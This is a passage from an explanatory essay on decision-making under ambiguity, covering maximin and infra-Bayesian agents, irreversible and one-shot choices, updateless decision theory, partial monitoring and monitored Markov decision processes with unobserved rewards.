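The news makes each saved dollar more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the future better overall, so the person can afford to spend more now. At *α* = 2 the second effect is stronger. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that better information favours flexibility in more cases than economists had thought, but confirms that it may not when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

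### How pessimism can hurry a permanent step

A maximin agent can value waiting less than an expected-value agent does, because news is valuable mainly when it is good, and a maximin agent gives good news as little probability as its credal set allows. In the project example, waiting for news is worth 4.5 to the expected-value agent and only 2.7 to the maximin agent. If the probability interval ran from 0 to 1, waiting to learn the state would be worth nothing to the maximin agent.

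Suppose someone offers the agent a sure 3 to give up the project forever, and the offer expires before the news arrives. The expected-value agent declines because it values waiting at 4.5. The maximin agent, with its interval from 0.3 to 0.7, accepts, so it makes an irreversible choice early because of its uncertainty.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example in which uncertainty about probabilities makes an investor act sooner. A project costs 145 and is now worth 100. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, so it reaches 150 after one rise and 225 after two. The investor values a payoff one period later at only a fifth of its size. After one rise, investing brings 150 − 145 = 5. If the probability of a second rise is ½, waiting is worth ½ × 0.2 × (225 − 145) = 8, so the investor waits. If the investor knows only that the probability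 is either ½ or ¼, waiting is worth 4 in the worst case, so the investor invests immediately after the first rise.

The result can reverse if uncertainty continues after the investment. Miao and Wang use sets of probability distributions that mix a known distribution, with weight 1 − *ε*, and any other distribution, with weight *ε*. An infra-Bayesian agent would get the same set for a single round by mixing, with the same weights, a law that gives the known distribution and a law that allows anything.

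Suppose an investor sees a new payoff in every period, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, and can invest only once, at a cost of 100. The discount factor is 0.9. By Miao and Wang's formulas, an investor who is sure of the distribution waits for a payoff of at least about 152. This threshold falls to 140 at *ε* = 0.5. At *ε* = 1 the investor accepts anything above 100, because waiting has no value in the worst case.

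If the investor instead pays 1,000 for a business whose profit varies in the same way in every period, the threshold for today's profit is again 152 when the investor is sure of the distribution. But the threshold rises to about 191 at *ε* = 0.1, and when *ε* is above one ninth, the investor never invests, even when today's profit is 200. This is because pessimism now lowers the value of the business more than it lowers the value of waiting. No series of good profits changes *ε* in this model, so the refusal is residual pessimism.

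Ending a search early can also be the pessimistic choice. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) describes a driver who wants to park as close as possible to a boat landing but can't see which spaces ahead are free. A maximin driver acts as if the lowest possible share of free spaces were the true one. If that share is one in a hundred, the driver should take the first free space within 68 places of the landing. A driver who knew that one in ten was free would pass up free spaces until six places from the landing.

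### Plans that the agent later abandons

To wait sensibly, an agent must know what it will do later. Maximin can make this difficult, as another of Riedel's examples shows. An agent watches two moves, each either up or down. The probability of "up" is either 1/3 for both moves or 2/3 for both, and the agent doesn't know which. It can stop once and keep the current payoff. Stopping at the beginning pays, say, 2.5. After one move, stopping pays 3 if the move was up and 1 if it was down. After two moves, stopping pays 6 if the moves differed and 0 if they were the same.

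The chance that the moves differ is 4/9 under either probability, so waiting to the end is worth 6 × 4/9, or about 2.67. This is more than 2.5, so the agent plans to wait. Then the first move is up. If the agent updates each probability distribution separately, the worst case is now a 2/3 probability of "up". The second move then has only a 1/3 chance of differing, so waiting is worth 2. The agent stops and takes 3, contrary to its plan.

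Before the first move, a high probability of "up" did not threaten the plan, because it would hurt the agent after a first "up" but help it just as much after a first "down". After the first move is "up", only the harm remains. An agent that foresees this change of mind can't count on following the original plan. It expects 3 after "up" and 2 after "down", or about 2.33 in the worst case, so it stops at the beginning and takes 2.5.

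Riedel's remedy is to allow only sets of probabilities for which this conflict can't arise. Here the set must also include distributions in which "up" has probability 1/3 on the first move and 2/3 on the second, and the reverse. In effect, Murphy can pick a new probability for every move. The agent then values waiting to the end at 2 from the start, so it takes the 2.5 and never has to abandon a plan. But this consistency requires discarding the knowledge that both moves have the same probability, so the remedy can add pessimism that learning would have removed.

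The infra-Bayesian update from the first section keeps the original set. After the first "up", it adds in the 4/3 that the plan would have contributed after "down" under either probability. Weighting the remaining payoffs by the probability of "up" gives

continuing: 4/3 + 1/3 × 4 = 8/3, or 4/3 + 2/3 × 2 = 8/3

stopping: 4/3 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3, or 4/3 + 2/3 × 3 = 10/3

The agent keeps to its plan because the plan as a whole has the better worst case. It therefore turns down a sure 3 for a gamble that may be worth only 2. Someone who cares only about what can still happen will find this hard to accept.

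### When doing nothing is permanent too

In the project example, never starting was worth exactly 0. If doing nothing brought a certain permanent loss of more than 2.6, the maximin agent would start the project even without news. Its refusal therefore depends on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. That assumption fails in climate policy. The OECD points out that money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but that warming continues while governments wait and may be irreversible.

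This is a familiar problem for the precautionary principle, a family of rules in environmental law and ethics. Its stronger versions require precautions whenever serious harm is possible, even without scientific certainty. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) argues that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. In earlier work, he objects more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. A new drug may have terrible side effects, but keeping it off the market may let patients die, so the principle forbids both approving and banning it.

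Maximin doesn't lead to this paralysis, because it ranks options instead of forbidding them. Suppose acting loses 8 in the first state and nothing in the second, while refraining loses nothing in the first and 8 in the second. If the agent knows nothing about which state is more likely, both options have a worst case of −8. But if Murphy can't foresee a coin toss, the agent can choose by tossing a coin, which gives an expected payoff of −4 in either state.

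Another problem arises when the worst cases are nearly equal. Suppose that in a bad state the agent loses 8 by acting and 8.1 by refraining, while in a good state it gains nothing by acting and 100 by refraining. If the probabilities of the two states are unconstrained, a maximin agent acts, giving up a possible gain of 100 to avoid an extra loss of 0.1.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered such objections by restricting the principle. Following John Rawls, Gardiner endorsed maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The second condition excludes the case with the possible 100. Gardiner also wanted to count only "realistic outcomes", a requirement that Hopster compares to similar ones from other philosophers. Without it, anyone could block a proposal, or the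 precaution against it, by inventing a catastrophe.

Critics doubt that one principle can cover all the cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his version matches our intuitions about the central environmental examples, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do better together. But it isn't obvious why an agent's designer should want a rule that matches intuitions about environmental examples. Gardiner's conditions are more useful to a designer as a test of when worst-case choice makes sense.

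The maximin agent in the project example fails this test because it gives up a possible 10, which matters on its own scale of value, to avoid a possible −8. Gardiner's conditions also don't support maximin when every option might end in catastrophe, because it makes little sense to be content with a guaranteed minimum that is intolerable.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't check such conditions before applying maximin within a law. A law that allows an equally bad catastrophe whatever the agent does has no effect on its choice. But a law that guarantees only the safety of inaction counts against acting, even if nobody has any evidence that acting is dangerous. A law about the routine alone counted against deviating in the same way.

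## Decisions that are made only once

A one-shot choice is one that an agent makes once, with no later choice of the same kind in which it could use what it learned. Such a choice is a problem for a learner even when it does no lasting harm. For example, suppose someone passing through a town for one night picks between two restaurants. A bad dinner is over by the next morning, but the lesson is useless because the traveller will never choose a restaurant in that town again.

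A trap differs from a one-shot decision in that the agent can't recover from it, even if the choice that leads to it comes up many times. Someone who walks to work along a cliff edge gets plenty of practice, but any of those walks could end in a fatal fall. The button from the discussion of traps has both problems, since the agent can press it only once and can't undo the result.

### A guarantee for one round

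Suppose one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can toss a coin to choose its first arm, and from the second round on it knows which arm is better. Its expected regret, averaged over *T* rounds, is 0.5/*T*, which is 0.0005 for a thousand rounds. With a single round it is 0.5, and no policy has a smaller worst-case expected regret. The same was true of Hutter's heaven and hell, but this problem contains no trap.

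The general bounds are empty over short horizons too. In the episodic setting of Appel and Kosoy, rewards are never negative, and the condition on their size keeps a law's maximin value at or below 1. The agent therefore can't fall short by more than 1 per episode, or *T* in total, so a bound on total regret says something only if it is below *T*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, as before, *H* × √(*S*³*AT*) is below *T* only when

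*T* > *H*² × *S*³ × *A*

With ten states and four actions, that takes 4,000 episodes if each episode has one step, and 400,000 if each has ten. For a single ten-step episode, the bound on regret is about 632, although the agent can lose at most 1.

The bound on the algorithm's forecasts becomes informative much sooner. For a finite set of laws, Appel and Kosoy prove that, with 95% probability, the forecasts exceed the actual rewards by at most about 4.1 × √*T* in total over *T* rounds. A forecast can't be more than 1 too high in any round, so the total can't exceed *T* anyway, and the bound is lower than that only from the seventeenth round on. It therefore doesn't help the traveller, who chooses only once.

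If the single choice instead counts as one round in a long life, the guarantee permits almost anything, because losing one whole round out of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the average regret.

Abram Demski, another agent theorist, pressed Kosoy in 2019 on agents that care mostly about the first round. At a discount factor of 0.1, for example, the first round carries 90% of the weight. Kosoy replied that the interesting agents start out ignorant and have to learn, so they must care about a longer future. That focus is reasonable for a learning theory, but it means the theory's guarantees don't cover one-shot choices.

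Maximin doesn't require repeated choices. An agent that already knows a true law can expect at least that law's maximin value on its first attempt, so in a one-shot choice the guarantee depends on what the agent knew beforehand.

### Whether the long run matters in a single case

The maximin value is an expected value, and it isn't obvious why an expected value should guide someone who will act only once. The philosopher Charles Peirce raised this difficulty in 1878. He took probability to be the share of cases in which a given kind of inference is true, so he thought it had no meaning in a single case. But he also imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has the reverse. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Peirce thought it would be foolish to deny that the man should choose the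 first pack, even though he will never draw again.

A rule based only on the worst outcome would rank the packs equally, since either can produce a black card. An infra-Bayesian agent compares expected values, so it chooses the first pack, which gives a 25/26 chance of happiness. It therefore relies on probabilities in a single case just as a Bayesian does, and Peirce's doubt applies to both.

Peirce's solution was for the man to care about everyone who might ever face such a choice. If a thousand people draw from the mostly red pack, about 962 will be happy. Peirce still held a similar view in his *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903). He thought it a good argument to tell a nervous passenger that only one steamer passage in thousands ends in serious harm. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to say that we can learn from the theory of chances what is wise in an individual case.

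This solution works less well for Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a million people in different places and years each buy one of the rain tickets from the first section, and each knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. Good and bad luck will largely cancel out, but the average payout could still be anywhere from $30 to $45. The maximin value of a ticket is $30 for the whole community, just as it is for one person. If a single choice affects everyone, there is no larger community to average over.

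In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson criticized the popular idea that repeating an unacceptable bet can make it acceptable. He had offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The series looks attractive because its expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is only about one in 2,300. Samuelson showed that the colleague was inconsistent if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. He would then want to refuse the hundredth toss whatever had happened before, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

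A maximin agent that values money in proportion to its amount would accept the bet, once or a hundred times, if it knew the coin was fair. If it knew only that its chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7, its worst-case expected value would be −$10 for one toss and −$1,000 for a hundred, so it would refuse both. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make the agent less cautious. The opportunity to change course does, which is why the agent in the earlier two-arm example needed much less confidence in the favourable law to try arm 1 when it had many rounds.

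### Few choices are wholly new

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that almost no choice is new in every respect. The traveller has never eaten in this town but has eaten in hundreds of others, and restaurants are much alike. This reply succeeds only if some law holds in both the familiar situations and the new one, and the agent has had enough experience of the familiar ones to learn it. The agent also must not give too much weight to rival laws that agree with this one about everything familiar but don't constrain what happens in the new case. The law itself must be specific enough about the new case that the worst case it allows there is acceptable.

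Known physics is a favourable test. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and its handling of objects fairly well, whereas the behaviour of people requires sets of probabilities. Suppose the robot has one chance to carry a crate across a plank that it has never seen. Crossing safely is worth 1, breaking the plank is worth 0, and refusing is worth 0.5. From thousands of other planks, the robot has learned a law under which a plank like this breaks at most once in a thousand crossings. A rival law has the same limit for every other plank but doesn't constrain this one, so Murphy would break it. If the rival has weight *u* and the general law has the rest, crossing scores

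(1 − *u*) × 0.999

and the robot crosses if *u* is below about one half. Experience with other planks can't change *u*, because the two laws agree about them. But "every plank" is a shorter description than "every plank except this one". A prior that favours simplicity therefore gives the rival much less weight, and the robot crosses. Spaceflight depends on the same kind of inference. Voyager 2 flew past Neptune only once, in 1989, and its navigators relied on laws of gravity that people had tested for three centuries in other places.

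A technology without precedent is much harder to decide about. Suppose an agent has to decide once whether to switch on a new kind of machine, with the same three payoffs. Under one law, at most one new technology in a thousand does serious damage. Under another, that limit holds only for technologies that resemble earlier ones, and anything may happen with the rest. Every past invention fits both laws, and neither is clearly simpler, since the second could be described as covering a narrower but more natural category. If the second law has a weight of 0.4, switching the machine on scores about 0.6, so the agent switches it on. If the weight is 0.5, the score is 0.4995 and the agent refuses. The decision depends on a judgement about which past cases are relevant, which no record of those cases can settle.

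Even a law that carries over may not be specific enough. Appel and Kosoy also mention an AI system that manages investments, and they list technological breakthroughs among the causes of hard-to-predict price movements. A law learned in ordinary markets might still hold after a breakthrough but not determine those movements.

Perhaps the agent could learn how often its laws carry over to new situations. Suppose it has learned that at most 50 out of any 1,000 first encounters go badly. Over 1,000 encounters, always going ahead is worth at least 950, compared with 500 for always refusing. But this law doesn't determine which 50 go badly, so if the agent cares about only one encounter, Murphy can make that one go badly, and the worst case of going ahead is 0. A law that capped the risk of each encounter separately at 5% would give 0.95. The same record of past encounters could fit both laws.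 An agent with a single choice at stake needs the second law, unless it shares Peirce's concern for the whole community, in which case it could act on the first.

### Getting it right on the first try

People sometimes succeed at a new task on the first try because they have thought it through. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, proposed that an agent that plays a game only once can still learn from calculations about similar games, which take the place of repeated play. According to *Logical Time*, agents that reason this way can predict each other well by examining what similar agents do in similar situations.

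In a 2019 exchange with Kosoy, Demski argued that an agent that learns only from events can't expect to succeed the first time, but one that also learns from calculation has had many tries before its first real one. Once such an agent understands the rules of chess, for example, it can practise against itself, and its progress is limited more by thinking time than by the number of real games.

Kosoy didn't accept this contrast between two types of agent, arguing that learning theory studies properties that any agent may or may not have. If there is a proof that no agent can have some property, an agent can't gain it by reasoning. Kosoy also asked how the agent would learn the rules of chess without experience. Demski replied that it would need experience to learn the rules, but that the same experience might not be enough to teach it to play well.

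Kosoy then sketched how calculation could make up for a shortage of observations. Suppose a short but slow program correctly describes part of the world. The agent can learn this from relatively few observations because the program is simple, but the program takes too long to run when the agent has to act. A much longer program gives the same answers quickly, but learning it from observation alone would take far more data. An agent with spare computing time can learn by calculation that the two programs agree, and then use the long one, relying on the evidence for the short one. Kosoy suggested a standard based on this, under which the amount of observation an agent needs depends on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the amount of calculation depends on the complexity of the mathematical one.

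In later notes, Kosoy adds that the agent often has to choose its calculations at random. If it always checked the same ones, Murphy could make those come out well and the rest badly.

So an agent can get some things right on the first try if it already knows the physics. The robot could simulate a million crossings and learn where to put its feet. But as in the button problem, no simulation would give it a reason to change *u*, because it has to build the simulator from one of the two laws.

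Kosoy has since described Demski's idea as even more powerful than it seemed at the time, and expects some results about repeated games to carry over to single games through calculation. A single game is harder to handle when the agents can read each other's programs but must first learn what such programs mean from encounters with many other agents. Kosoy believes this case has a solution but has only vague ideas about it.

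### Choosing the policy in advance

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything, and this can make it less cautious in a one-shot choice. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the agent gets an offer of the rain ticket or of the ticket that pays $100 on a dry day. Either would cost $40. Considered alone, the rain ticket is worth only $30 in the worst case, so the agent would refuse it. The policy of buying whichever ticket comes up has an expected profit of

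½ × (100*p* − 40) + ½ × (100 × (1 − *p*) − 40) = 10

where *p* is the probability of rain. The profit is $10 whatever *p* is. Buying only the dry ticket has a worst-case profit of $7.50. The agent therefore plans to buy either ticket, and if the coin selects the rain ticket, it pays $40 for it. The two possible offers hedge each other, although the agent will receive only one of them.

This advantage depends on the prior being right about the offer the seller did not make. If the seller had no dry tickets and the coin toss was a pretence, the agent has paid $40 for something that may be worth only $30.

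Demski makes a broader version of this complaint in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Updateless decision theory (UDT) also selects the policy that looks best from the prior. In the essay's main example, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Judged from the prior, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays even when it knows the coin landed tails. In Demski's variant, Omega returns every week with the same request about the same toss, and the agent keeps paying forever for the sake of a world it knows isn't the real one.

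In Demski's other example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such requests. If the rewards are large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, but a broad prior also includes worlds like the lizards' world. Demski concludes that applying UDT to a problem assumes that the prior describes the situation correctly. As one remedy, the essay considers having the agent eventually update on every fact it observes, so that it stops paying Omega after a while. That wouldn't help an agent that meets Omega only once, before it has had time to update.

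A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, apparently by Kosoy, accepts that no agent can both keep entirely to its prior and learn. It compares this to the problem of traps, where caution means relying on the prior and missing some opportunities. It recommends relying on the prior about physics and learning about logic. An agent that did this could keep improving its calculations until it made a one-shot choice, but its decision about the new machine would still depend on the weight its prior gave to the law that leaves the machine's effects open.

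## Consequences that are never observed

An agent can make the same choice thousands of times and learn nothing from it if it never observes the consequences. Suppose a cleaning robot picks one of two solvents every day. Both clean the floor equally well, but the vapour from one gives a headache to a neighbour whom the robot never meets. The headache passes by the next morning, so there is no trap. The robot also has plenty of rounds, but it can't learn which solvent is harmful because it never observes the headache.

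In the standard infra-Bayesian setting, Appel and Kosoy assume that the agent calculates its reward from its action and observation, using a function it knows from the start. If the designer leaves the headache out of that function, it doesn't count towards regret, just as the liver damage didn't in the doctor example.

### Separating the loss from the signal

Partial monitoring is the branch of learning theory that drops this assumption. In each round, the learner picks an action *a* and the environment picks an outcome *z*. The learner suffers a loss *L*(*a*, *z*) but sees only a signal *S*(*a*, *z*), where *L* and *S* can be any functions. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) explains that this framework includes two older problems. In a bandit problem, the signal is the loss itself. In a full-information game, the signal is enough to work out the loss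 that each action would have caused.

Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. For games with finitely many actions and outcomes, the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve over *T* rounds grows in one of only four ways. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the four classes and proved this for nearly all games with two outcomes. Bartók, Foster and colleagues completed the classification in 2014. Each class has a version of the solvent problem, in which a headache costs 1:

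| Class | Growth of regret | What the robot can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | It knows that solvent 1 never causes headaches |
| Easy | √*T* | The neighbour reports every evening |
| Hard | *T* to the power 2/3 | It can ask which solvent was harmful that day, but asking costs 1 |
| Hopeless | *T* | Nothing |

The power 2/3 arises because the robot loses something each time it asks. If it asks on *n* days, it loses about *n*. Its estimate of how often each solvent does harm is wrong by about 1/√*n*, which can lose it about *T*/√*n* more over its whole life. The two losses are equal when *n* is *T* to the power 2/3. Over a million days, leaving out constants, the robot asks on 10,000 of them and loses about 0.01 per day, compared with 0.001 in the easy version.

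A game is hopeless if the signals don't determine which of the actions that might be best is better. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, gives the exact condition for comparing two actions *a* and *b*. There must be some function *v* such that, for every outcome *z*,

*L*(*a*, *z*) − *L*(*b*, *z*) = the sum, over all actions *c*, of *v*(*c*, *S*(*c*, *z*))

The condition means that someone who tried every action and saw only the signals could work out the difference in loss. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls a game globally observable if it meets this kind of condition, and hopeless if it doesn't. In the hard version of the solvent problem, the answer to the robot's question gives the difference. In the hopeless version, the right-hand side is the same for every *z*, while the left-hand side is 1 for one outcome and −1 for the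 other, so no *v* works.

The classification concerns only how regret grows with the horizon, so an easy game can still take very long to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that in the bounds then known for easy games, the constant in front of √*T* could be arbitrarily large.

### Matching pennies in the dark

Lattimore calls the hopeless version of this game "matching pennies in the dark", a name from Vianney Perchet. The learner loses 1 whenever its action matches the outcome and sees the same blank signal every time.

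Consider a world where solvent 1 is harmful every day and another where solvent 2 is. The robot sees the same things in both, so it uses solvent 1 on the same expected number of days, *n*, in both. The best single action causes no headaches in either world, so the robot's regret is

*n* in the first world

*T* − *n* in the second world

These add up to *T*, so at least one of them is *T*/2 or more, whatever the robot does. The average regret in the worse world therefore stays at 0.5 per day or higher, however long the robot lives. The button problem had the same arithmetic, but there it depended on a choice the agent couldn't undo, whereas the robot can switch solvents every morning.

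The bit-guessing agent from the first section also scored 0.5 on the bits that its law left open, but it saw each bit afterwards and could learn from it, which the robot can't do. Suppose the robot has a law with weight *w* under which solvent 1 is always the harmful one, and another law that leaves open which solvent is harmful. By the same calculation as for the button, the robot tosses a coin if *w* is below one half and always uses solvent 2 if *w* is above one half. Since *w* stays the same however many days pass, this is the problem of non-identified parameters again, except that even trying both actions doesn't help.

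### Rustichini's benchmark

In 1999 the economist Aldo Rustichini proposed comparing the learner with a more modest rival. The rival knows how often each action produces each signal, which anyone could learn by trying all the actions, but it knows nothing else about the outcomes. Let *x* be the true distribution of outcomes and *π* a mix of actions, such as "each solvent with probability one half". In Lattimore's formulation,

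*V*(*π*, *x*) = the highest expected loss of *π* under any distribution that produces the same signals as *x*

*V*\*(*x*) = the lowest value of *V*(*π*, *x*) that any mix *π* can achieve

The learner's regret is the sum of *V* for the mixes it uses, minus *T* times the value of *V*\* at the average distribution of outcomes.

In matching pennies in the dark, every distribution produces the same blank signal. If the robot uses solvent 1 with probability *p*, its worst expected loss is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. So *V*\* is 0.5, and a robot that chooses its solvent by tossing a fair coin every day has zero regret.

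The coin causes exactly as many headaches as before, and it was already the best policy under the old benchmark, where its regret was *T*/2. The guarantee returns only because the benchmark is now a worst case, which an infra-Bayesian would call the maximin value of a law. The set of distributions that produce the same signals is a credal set, and Rustichini's rival plays against a Murphy who can choose any distribution in it.

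Signals can still improve the guarantee. Suppose a lamp sometimes lights up after the robot has chosen, but only on days when solvent 2 is harmful. If it lights up on 70% of days, solvent 2 is harmful at least that often, so the robot should always use solvent 1, which then causes headaches on at most 30% of days. If the lamp lights up on only 30% of days, solvent 2 could be harmful on anything from 30% to 100% of days. The best the robot can guarantee is headaches on at most half of days, so it keeps tossing the coin. If solvent 2 is harmful every day, tossing the coin leads to headaches on half of days, while always using solvent 1 would cause none.

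No game is hopeless under this benchmark, which Lattimore says is essentially why people use it. Lattimore reports a bound by Kwon and Perchet under which regret never has to grow faster than *T* to the power 2/3. Lattimore also found a game where regret grows about as fast as *T* to the power 4/7, so the old four classes don't apply to this benchmark.

Rustichini's benchmark is a sensible way to judge the learner because it doesn't penalise the learner for missing what no signal could have revealed. But zero regret no longer means that the agent is doing well by the neighbour. Kosoy's phrase about assuming the worst only of the "unknowable" correctly describes the robot's policy, but everything that matters in this problem is unknowable.

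### Rewards that the agent is never shown

Partial monitoring usually treats each round as a separate choice. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents whose actions change the state of the world. The environment always generates a reward, but a "monitor" added to the ordinary MDP determines whether the agent sees it or only a mark meaning "unobserved". For example, a household robot's monitor might be its owner, who complains about spilled water only when at home, even though the spill is just as bad when the owner is out.

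Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of treating a missing reward on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, some squares give −10, and each monitored step gives −0.2. An agent that counts missing rewards as zero walks over the −10 squares with monitoring off and asks for monitoring only where the reward is positive. An agent that skips its update whenever the reward is missing ends up always asking for monitoring. In the version where it must press a button to turn monitoring on, it moves at random while monitoring is off.

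A third method solves every version. The agent keeps an average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each state and uses that average when the reward is missing. Parisi and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, it can observe every reward at least some of the time, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

Optimism usually leads agents to explore, but it can fail to do so when consequences go unobserved. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, and sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth as much as possible, so it takes the nearer one. It has no reason to press the button first, so it never learns that its assumption is wrong.

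Some rewards may stay invisible whatever the agent does. For such cases Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for the policy that would be best if every reward that can never be observed had its lowest possible value. Their algorithm switches between two kinds of episode:

- In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the minimum for any reward it has never seen and is optimistic about everything else it is unsure of.
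- In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and looks for rewards it has never seen. The bonus for trying an action again shrinks with every failure to see its reward.

The bonus is an upper estimate of the chance that a single try will reveal the reward. After *n* failures it is 1 − e^(−*b*/*n*), where the constant *b* sets how persistent the agent is. With *b* = 3, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. The observe episodes are necessary because pessimism alone would keep the agent away from rewards it could have seen with some effort, as it did with the harmless button.

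Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within *ε* of the best worst-case value at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

*S* × *A* × *H* / (*ε*³ × (1 − *γ*)⁵ × *ρ*)

where *S* and *A* count the states and actions, *H* is the longest possible episode and *ρ* is the smallest chance, above zero, of observing a reward. If the monitor works only one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times larger than with a perfect monitor. Kazemipour and colleagues show for a simpler problem that this dependence on *ρ* is essentially unavoidable. The bound is very large in any case. At *γ* = 0.99, the discount term alone multiplies it by ten billion.

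The algorithm learned much faster than this in experiments. One grid had a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some squares whose rewards the agent could never see. The agent learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* kept visiting the unobservable squares because it never corrected its random initial guess about them. Across 48 other test problems, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the rest.

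However, the invisible squares in that grid really did carry a penalty of 10, so the pessimistic assumption was correct by design. Kazemipour and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an agent never goes left because it can't see what is there, even if it is a treasure chest. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm finds the maximin policy, but not how often that policy is a good one. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older algorithm would eventually find the maximin policy too if its initial guesses were pessimistic.

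Setting every invisible reward to its minimum also discards knowledge about how the rewards are related. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for a day without a headache and 0 otherwise, and can also clean with plain water for a guaranteed 0.3. Since it never sees the rewards for the solvents, it counts both as 0 and chooses water. But exactly one solvent is harmful each day, so tossing a coin between them would guarantee an average reward of 0.5.

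An agent can sometimes do better by generalizing. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) train a neural network on states where the agent can see rewards, then use it to predict rewards in other states. Their simulated plant-watering robot can then act nearly optimally in some problems that are formally unsolvable when every state is treated separately. They also find that the network can extrapolate wrongly, much as a robot that had only watered ferns might overwater a cactus. To guard against this, they sample *N* reward models and improve the policy against the average of the *k* worst. This is ordinary averaging when *k* equals *N*, and close to maximin when *k* is small and *N* is large. As with the robot and the plank, the agent needs some reason to believe that the unseen case resembles the seen ones, and no reward it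 observes can confirm that.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which predates infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy (2019) looked for conditions under which an agent can learn to pursue something it doesn't perceive. The essay opens with the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she may never see the result.

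Kosoy first shows that the general problem is unlearnable even without traps, using an example much like the dark version of matching pennies. Two actions lead to a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which action leads where, and both states look the same. An agent that knew would earn 1 in every round after the first. Replacing the true reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen hides this regret, because at even odds the expected value is always ½. Kosoy concludes that one has to analyse the invisible reward itself.

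According to Kosoy, the example goes wrong because it assigns different rewards to states that no experiment could tell apart, as if Alice cared about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affected nothing. Kosoy therefore defines rewards on "instrumental states", each of which specifies how likely every observation would be under every course of action the agent could take from then on. Two states that give the same probabilities of observations whatever the agent does are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The reward must also be continuous, and the reward of a lottery between two states must be the probability-weighted average of their rewards.

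Kosoy proves that for every such reward there is an experiment that is certain to end and that gives, on average, the correct reward for the state in which it began. The experiment may destroy what it measures, as in the essay's example of an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. The agent can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. It has to look now and then to learn what the levers do, and must otherwise keep the shutter closed.

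Kosoy also proves a regret bound for the case where the agent observes the state but doesn't know what it is worth, such as a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The agent's average regret shrinks about as fast as the cube root of

(*τ* + *t*) × (1 − *γ*) × ln(1/(1 − *γ*))

leaving out factors for the complexity of the reward functions. Here *t* is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and *τ* measures how much the agent can lose by being in a bad state, which is finite only if there are no traps. Treating 1/(1 − *γ*) as the length of the agent's life, this matches the growth of regret in the hard class, where the learner also has to pay to look.

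Kosoy's definition restores learning for consequences that are hidden but checkable, such as those Alice could in principle discover by traveling to Africa. It excludes consequences that no experiment could reveal, and it works poorly for anything that happens after the agent's death. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that could block a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, all futures in which it is destroyed form a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether or not the person it protected survives. Kosoy notes that one could allow unobservable rewards by giving up learnability and requiring only Bayes-optimality, "but at a high cost".

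### Effects that no one will live to see

Alice's donation also has consequences that she couldn't check by travelling. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and their effects could outweigh all the effects Alice intended. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness.

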